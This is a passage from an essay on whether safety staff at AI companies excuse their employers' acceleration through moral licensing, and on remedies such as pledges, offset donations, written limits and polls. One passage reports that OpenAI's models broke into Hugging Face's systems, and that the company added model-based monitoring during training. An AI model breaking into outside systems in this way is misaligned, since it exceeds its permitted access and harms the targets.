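Testing people twice lets the first session affect the second. People who remember giving the decision a 7 may give it a 7 again to be consistent, which would hide a real effect. They may also guess the purpose of the survey when the second session is almost the same as the first. And people who describe their safety work first may still feel good about it when they do the neutral task.

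To limit these problems, the experimenters could wait several weeks between sessions, randomize the order, and use two different decisions of similar seriousness. But answers about different decisions, given weeks apart, will be less closely correlated. If the correlation fell to 0.5, the test would need about 350 people, nearly everyone in Olson's count. If the second session were unusable, the experimenters would have only the first, and 210 people split into two groups would give them about a one-in-five chance of detecting the effect.

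Even 210 people would be more than half of the 373, and they would have to take part twice. By comparison, about 10% of Anthropic's staff signed the July petition on its first evening, and signing took a few minutes. The safety staff who volunteered might also be unusually interested in whether their judgement is biased, so the result might not apply to their colleagues.

### Evidence without an experiment

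Researchers could also follow people who move between safety and capabilities teams, and ask them the same questions before and after the move. If doing safety work licenses people, those who move into safety should become more accepting of acceleration than similar colleagues who stay put. If ties to colleagues matter more, their views should shift towards those of their new team, which could make them less accepting. Moral credentials are not used up, so people who move from safety to capabilities should keep their licence. Dissonance could also make them more accepting, because their new job conflicts more with their old views.

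But people usually choose to move, and may do so because their opinions have already changed. Moves that employees didn't choose, such as those after OpenAI dissolved its mission alignment team in February 2026, would be better evidence, but they involve few people. Moves between companies are even harder to study. Fortune reported that Google DeepMind was enforcing noncompete clauses that kept some researchers from joining a rival for six to 12 months, so researchers may stay there only because leaving is difficult.

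To measure selection, researchers could survey all candidates when they receive a job offer, then repeat the survey each year with those who join. If those who join are already much less critical at the offer stage than those who decline, and their answers then stay the same, selection explains more than licensing does.

Public records are easier to obtain, though they contain less information. The July petition's website lists signatories with their job titles, but many of the titles are too vague for a direct comparison of safety staff with others. An outsider could instead check how many of the people named on each company's safety papers signed, and how many of those named on its technical reports on new models did. Anonymous signatures would still skew the comparison if safety staff were more likely than others to withhold their names.

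Political donations are also public, and unlike signatures they cost money. Pho and Waldron (2026) reported in *OpenAI workers ditched their boss' politics for Anthropic's* that OpenAI employees' donations diverged from their chief's politics and aligned with Anthropic's. American campaign records list the employer and occupation of larger donors, so it may be possible to compare safety and capabilities staff in a similar way. But a donation reflects a person's politics in general, and someone can support a candidate who wants AI regulation while going along with every decision at work.

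### Access and confidentiality

Only the companies know exactly who works on safety, so outside researchers need their help to draw a proper sample. An executive has little reason to agree to a study that might show that the company's safety team is biased. A company that ran the study itself could also withhold an unwelcome result, unless it had committed in advance to publishing it.

Staff also have reasons to be careful. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a breach of trust. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said they had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. The three disputed this. Korbak said he was told he was dismissed for how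 he had communicated with METR, which was investigating the break-in at Hugging Face, although talking to METR was his job. The researchers feared that the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged people from disagreeing openly.

Whichever account is right, a safety researcher who reads about the case may hesitate to tell a university team what they think of an early training run. In an ordinary survey, this fear would look like acceptance, and an analyst could mistake it for licensing. In the experiment, it would affect both groups equally, but it could hide a real difference by pushing too many answers towards "no objection". Describing an invented company would help, because participants would not have to reveal anything about a real decision.

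Anonymity also takes more than removing names. Mentat mentions reports that xAI's safety team had only two or three people, so a company name and a job title could identify someone. The university team would need to collect very few personal details and publish only results that combine several companies.

The condition in which colleagues see the answers is the hardest to run fairly, because a participant who objects strongly could face consequences at work. The team could warn people beforehand and let them withdraw, but the strongest objectors would be the most likely to leave, which would make the group look more accepting than it originally was. A safer version would show each answer only to safety staff at other companies, who have less influence over the participant's career. But it would be a weaker test of what happens in a meeting like the one about the April start, where the participant's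 own manager is present.

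## What can safety staff and their employers do about it?

Safety staff can guard against licensing without waiting for an experiment, and some have suggested ways to do it. No known study has tested whether these suggestions reduce licensing, so each has to be judged by which mechanism it would interrupt and what its other effects would be. Since the licensing effect is probably small and may be zero, measures that are easy to adopt deserve more attention than drastic ones.

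### A pledge for safety staff

In 2026 Leo Gao, the OpenAI researcher who called for a coordinated slowdown, proposed a pledge for safety staff at AI companies. Signers would promise not to work on capabilities. They would also refuse any project, even one the company called safety work, unless they judged that it did more good than harm. They would acknowledge that capabilities work, or work that is safety work only in name, can be an easier way to win promotion and respect, and would commit to resisting that incentive. Gao later added a promise to stay in touch with people outside the frontier companies whose views on safety the signer respects, and to let them criticize the signer's reasons for thinking the work helps.

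Gao reported following roughly these rules for five years at OpenAI. Under them, Gao avoided any project to make training on people's ratings work better, despite many chances to join one. The closest Gao came was studying how models learn to exploit flaws in the ratings.

Some people in the discussion thought Gao's pledge was too weak, because safety staff help the company build stronger models just by working there. Others thought it banned the wrong thing. Techniques that make a model do what its developers intend also make it more useful, so a researcher who avoids every contribution to capabilities may also avoid the most important safety work. One commenter preferred a promise to take only projects close to the most useful thing one could do, with any boost to capabilities counted against the project. A supporter of the pledge replied that people overestimate the good they do and underestimate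 the boost, so the rule should err toward avoiding capabilities work. But Gao's pledge also leaves signers to judge each project for themselves, and another commenter expected that to give them one more reason to convince themselves their work was harmless.

The pledge could even encourage licensing. A signer might treat each refused capabilities project as a good deed, like the participants who looked back on racist choices they had passed up. Going by Cascio and Plant's results, the promise alone might be enough to cause licensing. The larger problem is that the pledge covers only the signer's own projects, so the invented researcher could keep it and still say nothing about the April start. Contact with outside critics is the part most likely to help, but only if the critics ask about the company's decisions as well as the research.

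One commenter doubted that people would keep such a pledge, and pointed to Turner (2026), *Why I left Google DeepMind*. Alexander Turner, then a researcher there, spent the first months of 2026 trying to stop Google from selling AI to the US military without limits on autonomous weapons. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, had signed a pledge in 2018 never to support the development or use of such weapons. Dean co-signed a legal brief backing Anthropic in its dispute with the Pentagon. Turner asked him to use his influence against Google's deal too, but does not think Dean did so. Turner resigned after Google signed the deal, while Dean stayed. By August Dean had left to start a company. Turner credited him with honoring the pledge, but noted that no public information linked his departure to the deal.

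This is one side of the story, and Turner warns that readers cannot check the parts about private conversations. It still shows a weakness in pledges of this kind. If Dean's promise is read narrowly, he could keep it by not working on weapons, but if it is read broadly, he broke it by staying. When a pledge names no event or date, signers can choose how to interpret it once they are under pressure.

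### Paying for the harm

The commenter who suggested that staff offset capabilities work with donations asked how much they would have to give. The commenter guessed that spending on capabilities was about 1,000 times spending on safety, and thought that if everyone at these companies gave 10% of their pay, the ratio might fall to about 10 to 1. That would require pay to be nearly all of the companies' spending. If pay were a fifth of it, the donations would be 2% of spending and the ratio would be about 50 to 1. Another participant guessed that the right donation was around 100% of pay, reasoning that safety work does far more good than the same amount of capabilities work does harm, but is hard to buy with money.

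Critics objected that a person who works at a frontier company for the sake of safety, and then donates to the same sort of safety work, relies on the same beliefs for both, so if those beliefs are wrong, both the job and the donation fail. To hedge against being wrong, an engineer would have to fund something that helps in that case, such as a group campaigning against their employer's plans. Critics also objected that a promise to donate does not limit the money's effects, since a project billed as safety can speed up AI development.

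Some invented numbers show how much this uncertainty costs. Suppose an engineer gives $50,000, which would exactly make up for a year of capabilities work if it did what the engineer hopes. Say there is a 50% chance that it does, a 30% chance that it does nothing, and a 20% chance that it speeds up AI by as much as the engineer's own work did. On average the donation makes up for

0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3

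of the harm, so the engineer would have to give about $167,000 to break even. And the larger gift still has a one-in-five chance of backfiring, which would leave the total harm more than four times as large as the work alone would have caused.

Another objection was that donating to a good cause gives people a reason to keep earning a high salary, and so to do whatever the company asks. One participant suggested giving everything above about $100,000 a year to a randomly chosen, ineffective charity, so that money would stop influencing the employee. This would deal with pay as a source of bias, but it would do little about licensing and would waste most of the money.

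### When does a good deed cancel a harm?

Philosophers and bloggers argued about offsetting long before anyone applied it to AI. In *Ethics Offsets*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2015) starts with a traveler who pays an environmental group to remove at least as much carbon as a flight emits. He also imagines a tourist who visits a dictatorship and donates to its opponents. He considers the visit acceptable if the people living there would prefer the visit and the donation together to neither. He then asks, if $3,340 given to a health charity saves a life, may a millionaire give a hundred times that much and murder someone he dislikes? Alexander has no fully satisfying answer, though he worries that less careful people would cross the same line.

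Alexander's later essay *Axiology, Morality, Law* (2017) quotes the philosopher Amanda Askell, who concludes that we may, at best, offset trivial wrongs. The worse an act is, she argues, the less likely it is that doing it and making up for it is the best choice available. She adds that a society that accepted this kind of trade would be a terrible place to live, and that people who get used to offsetting their wrongs will probably do less good overall than people who try to be as moral as they can.

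Alexander instead thinks people can offset acts that merely make the world worse, but not acts that break a rule others rely on. On this view, a power plant may emit a million tons of carbon if its owner prevents 1.1 million tons elsewhere. Spitting in a stranger's face does far less damage, but donating to prevent other people from spitting would not make it acceptable.

Most people do not think that training AI models breaks such a rule, so Alexander's theory would seem to let an engineer offset it. But he admits that if activists are trying to make eating meat unacceptable, a person who eats meat and donates is getting in their way, and the donation does not repair that. Gao's pledge is an attempt to create a rule of this kind for safety staff. If a company had promised to have its tests ready before training began, Alexander's theory also would not let an employee who helped it start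 early make up for the breach of trust with a donation. One critic of offsetting said that nobody can offset building something that ends the world.

Carbon offsets are the most favorable case, because carbon dioxide mixes through the whole atmosphere and a ton removed in one place makes up for a ton emitted in another. But readers of *Ethics Offsets* pointed out that new trees take years to absorb what a factory emits today, and that some offsets pay farmers to avoid emissions they would never have produced. An offset cancels a harm if it prevents the same sort of harm to the same people, does so in time, and would not have happened anyway. Otherwise it may still do good, but it eases the conscience without making up for the harm.

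Few donations from AI company staff would clearly meet this standard, and neither would the invented researcher's work. The forty tests already exist, whatever the company does in April, and they were built for the present model. They cannot cancel the added danger of a stronger model that nobody can yet test, so the researcher would be wrong to think of them as making up for the early start.

The first commenter on Alexander's essay raised a more basic objection, that only the traveler's own decision links the offset to the flight. The traveler could pay for the carbon and stay home. Alexander replied that this reasoning ends with people giving away everything they have, and that it is better to fix a high but limited share to give and feel free about the rest. His answer also helps against moral credits. People who fix their share in advance owe it whatever their employer does, so they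 cannot treat it as making up for going along with a particular decision.

### Writing down one's limits in advance

Another suggestion, from a discussion about whether anyone should work at these companies, is for staff to write down in advance what would make them reconsider the job and what would make them leave. This addresses moral credentials, because a researcher who decides in January what would be unacceptable has less room in March to choose the kinder interpretation. The evidence is indirect, and the measure may do less than the theory implies, since Rotella and colleagues found no reliable link between ambiguity and licensing.

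Events at OpenAI in 2026 show how much the wording of a commitment matters. A safety researcher there could have written in June, "If one of our models does serious harm outside the company, I will object in writing to training a stronger one until we have fixed the cause." OpenAI's models then broke into Hugging Face's systems. On August 18 the company announced a pause in some of its model work after finding that its next model, Astra, posed potentially critical cybersecurity risks, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). It also announced new controls, including more use of AI models to monitor other models during training and testing. On August 28 it began training a significantly more powerful model.

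The break-in triggers the note, but it is less clear whether the company had fixed the cause. The researcher could point to the company's effort. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that the controls would add 20% on average to the computing needed for parts of training, and that OpenAI said they had required substantial engineering work. That effort is only weak evidence that the controls would stop another break-in. The company also told reporters that the safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". Honest colleagues could disagree about whether the note required an objection, and a researcher who sees themselves as very cautious might too easily decide that it did not.

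The pause itself adds to the temptation. Days earlier, Anthropic had insisted that it did not need to slow down because its safety measures were good enough. A researcher who was proud that OpenAI had paused when its rival had not might feel that the pause had earned the company its next training run, which would be vicarious licensing.

A better note would say, "I will object in writing before we train a stronger model unless I can confirm that someone outside the training team has recreated the incident with the new controls on, and that the controls stopped it." On August 28 the researcher then has a yes-or-no question to answer, and the answer doesn't depend on what the controls cost or what a rival does. If the controls passed the test, the researcher can stay quiet for a reason they chose in advance.

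Even this note covers only one type of incident, and new facts may show that its request is wrong. The researcher should be free to change it, but should write down why, preferably before the next decision is due. The note could also backfire if planning to object feels as satisfying as objecting. Naming the memo's recipient and a delivery deadline makes that less likely. Setting a line can also make everything short of it seem fine as long as nobody crosses it.

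Companies can write the same kind of condition into their policies, which would help staff who don't want to object alone. But executives can rewrite a policy, as Anthropic's did in February 2026. A private note stays the same when the company's rules change, so a researcher can at least see how far the rules have moved from it.

### Judging the company apart from one's own work

Buteau and Bagiński argue in *Safety researchers should take a public stance* that many people who join frontier companies to reduce the danger think the race is unacceptably likely to end in human extinction or loss of power, and would prefer a ban on artificial general intelligence. They want these people to say so publicly. Whether or not that is good advice, it separates two questions that moral licensing would confuse, since a researcher can think that their own job is worth doing and still think that what their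 employer is doing is wrong.

Someone who replied to *Safety researchers should take a public stance* rejected its advice. They thought that a ban might be good in theory but was not politically achievable, that governments would probably implement it badly, and that alignment was not so hard that every current plan was doomed. These are claims about the world that others can dispute, and none depends on how much good the person's own work does, so an answer like this is more reassuring than a list of one's safety projects.

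One way to keep the questions apart is to judge a decision before going over the safety work that preceded it. In Sah and Loewenstein's study, doctors judged gifts more strictly when they answered before thinking about their hardships. The parallel is loose, but the order is easy to copy. A manager who wants honest views on the April start could ask for them at the beginning of a meeting, before the team presents its year of tests. A researcher working alone could first consider what they would think if a competitor had made the same decision.

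This would mainly counter moral credentials, by keeping a person's record from coloring their view of the decision. It could backfire through moral credits, because criticizing one's employer can also feel like a good deed. Someone who has told friends that the company is reckless may feel freer to say nothing at work.

A person outside the company may be a better judge, because they have less reason to be impressed by the researcher's record. Effron's participants overestimated how far their past decisions would convince observers of their virtue, so an outsider's opinion might correct a researcher's inflated view of themselves. Asking an outsider would also remove some of the influence of pay and friendships. To reduce that influence further, people have suggested that staff live well below their salaries and keep friends outside the company.

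An outsider helps only if the researcher does not choose them for being sympathetic. An admirer could make things worse, since Rotella and colleagues found licensing mainly when others were watching. The outsider will also lack facts that the researcher may not be allowed to share. After OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers over the handling of sensitive information, few employees are likely to discuss an unreleased model with a friend. Researchers can instead describe an invented company that faces the same choice, or ask only about what is already public.

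### Asking the staff

An anonymous poll addresses the reputation account most directly because it removes the audience. It should also reveal when people are relying on moral credits, but not when they are relying on moral credentials, so strong support in a poll would not rule out licensing.

A poll of all technical staff would also show what share objects and whether that share is falling, if it asked the same questions every few months and reported safety staff separately. Mills spoke to more than two dozen people, but those interviews can't show how many of their colleagues agree. The July petition has a count, but its signers put their support on record, most of them by name. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* also proposes asking employees what stops them from signing a conditional pledge, which could help distinguish those held back by fear or pay from those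 who aren't concerned.

Whoever runs a poll can cancel it. At a conference in Paris in February 2026, leaders of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI said they hoped to poll members on a statement supporting Anthropic against the Pentagon. A show of hands was almost unanimous in favor. Turner, who paid for membership to vote, says that the poll never took place and that the association's director gave a series of different reasons. A company that polled its staff on acceleration would have stronger reasons to drop an awkward question. An outside organization could hold the answers, with a publication date the company agreed to beforehand.

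Executives could still cite the poll as proof that they listen, and then do nothing. Employees might feel that they had objected by ticking a box. The company could reduce both risks by promising a written reply if, say, a third of the staff called a decision unsafe.

Managers also influence whether people see safety work as progress made or as a commitment to keep. The difference between progress and commitment changed people's behavior in one experiment, which has no known retest. It matters because moral credits build up as people count their achievements. A team could open its quarterly review with the models that lack adequate tests before listing the tests it finished. This takes little effort, but a team that never hears what it has achieved may lose heart. A manager who tells staff that they are committed to the company's mission, rather than to safety, may also make them less willing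 to object when the company moves faster.

### The cost of overcorrecting

Safety staff who take licensing seriously can overcorrect for it. Suppose they rate their objection to a decision from 0 to 10, with a standard deviation of 2 points. An effect of 0.15 standard deviations, the size in Many Labs 3, would lower their ratings by 0.3 points. A researcher who added a full point to allow for bias would overshoot by 0.7 points, or by the full point if the true effect were zero. Executives also learn to ignore safety staff who object to everything.

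These measures can also cause guilt. A researcher who distrusts every feeling of satisfaction may be unable to accept a good plan, or may choose projects because they feel like penance, which would be a form of offsetting that only eases the conscience. The guilt is also spread unevenly, because people who worry about bias will apply the measures strictly, while people who never worry will skip them.

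The same unevenness could drive the most cautious people out. Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, reported a former researcher's claim that nearly half of the company's staff working on the safety of artificial general intelligence had left. Some of that may be ordinary turnover, which one participant in the online debates described as high throughout the company. One defender of staying guessed that if shaming AI researchers led only some of the worried ones to quit, while most of the unworried stayed, progress would slow by 1% and the field's awareness of the risks would drop by 10%. Critics answer that some people do more good by leaving, and cite Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI and then warned the public about AI.

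Researchers can still write down their limits, but a note that lists only reasons to object or resign will bias them against the company's decision. They should also write down what would be good enough, such as working tests for the new model before training starts and a named person with the power to stop it. If the company meets those conditions, they can support the decision without wondering whether a year of safety work has made them too easy to please.
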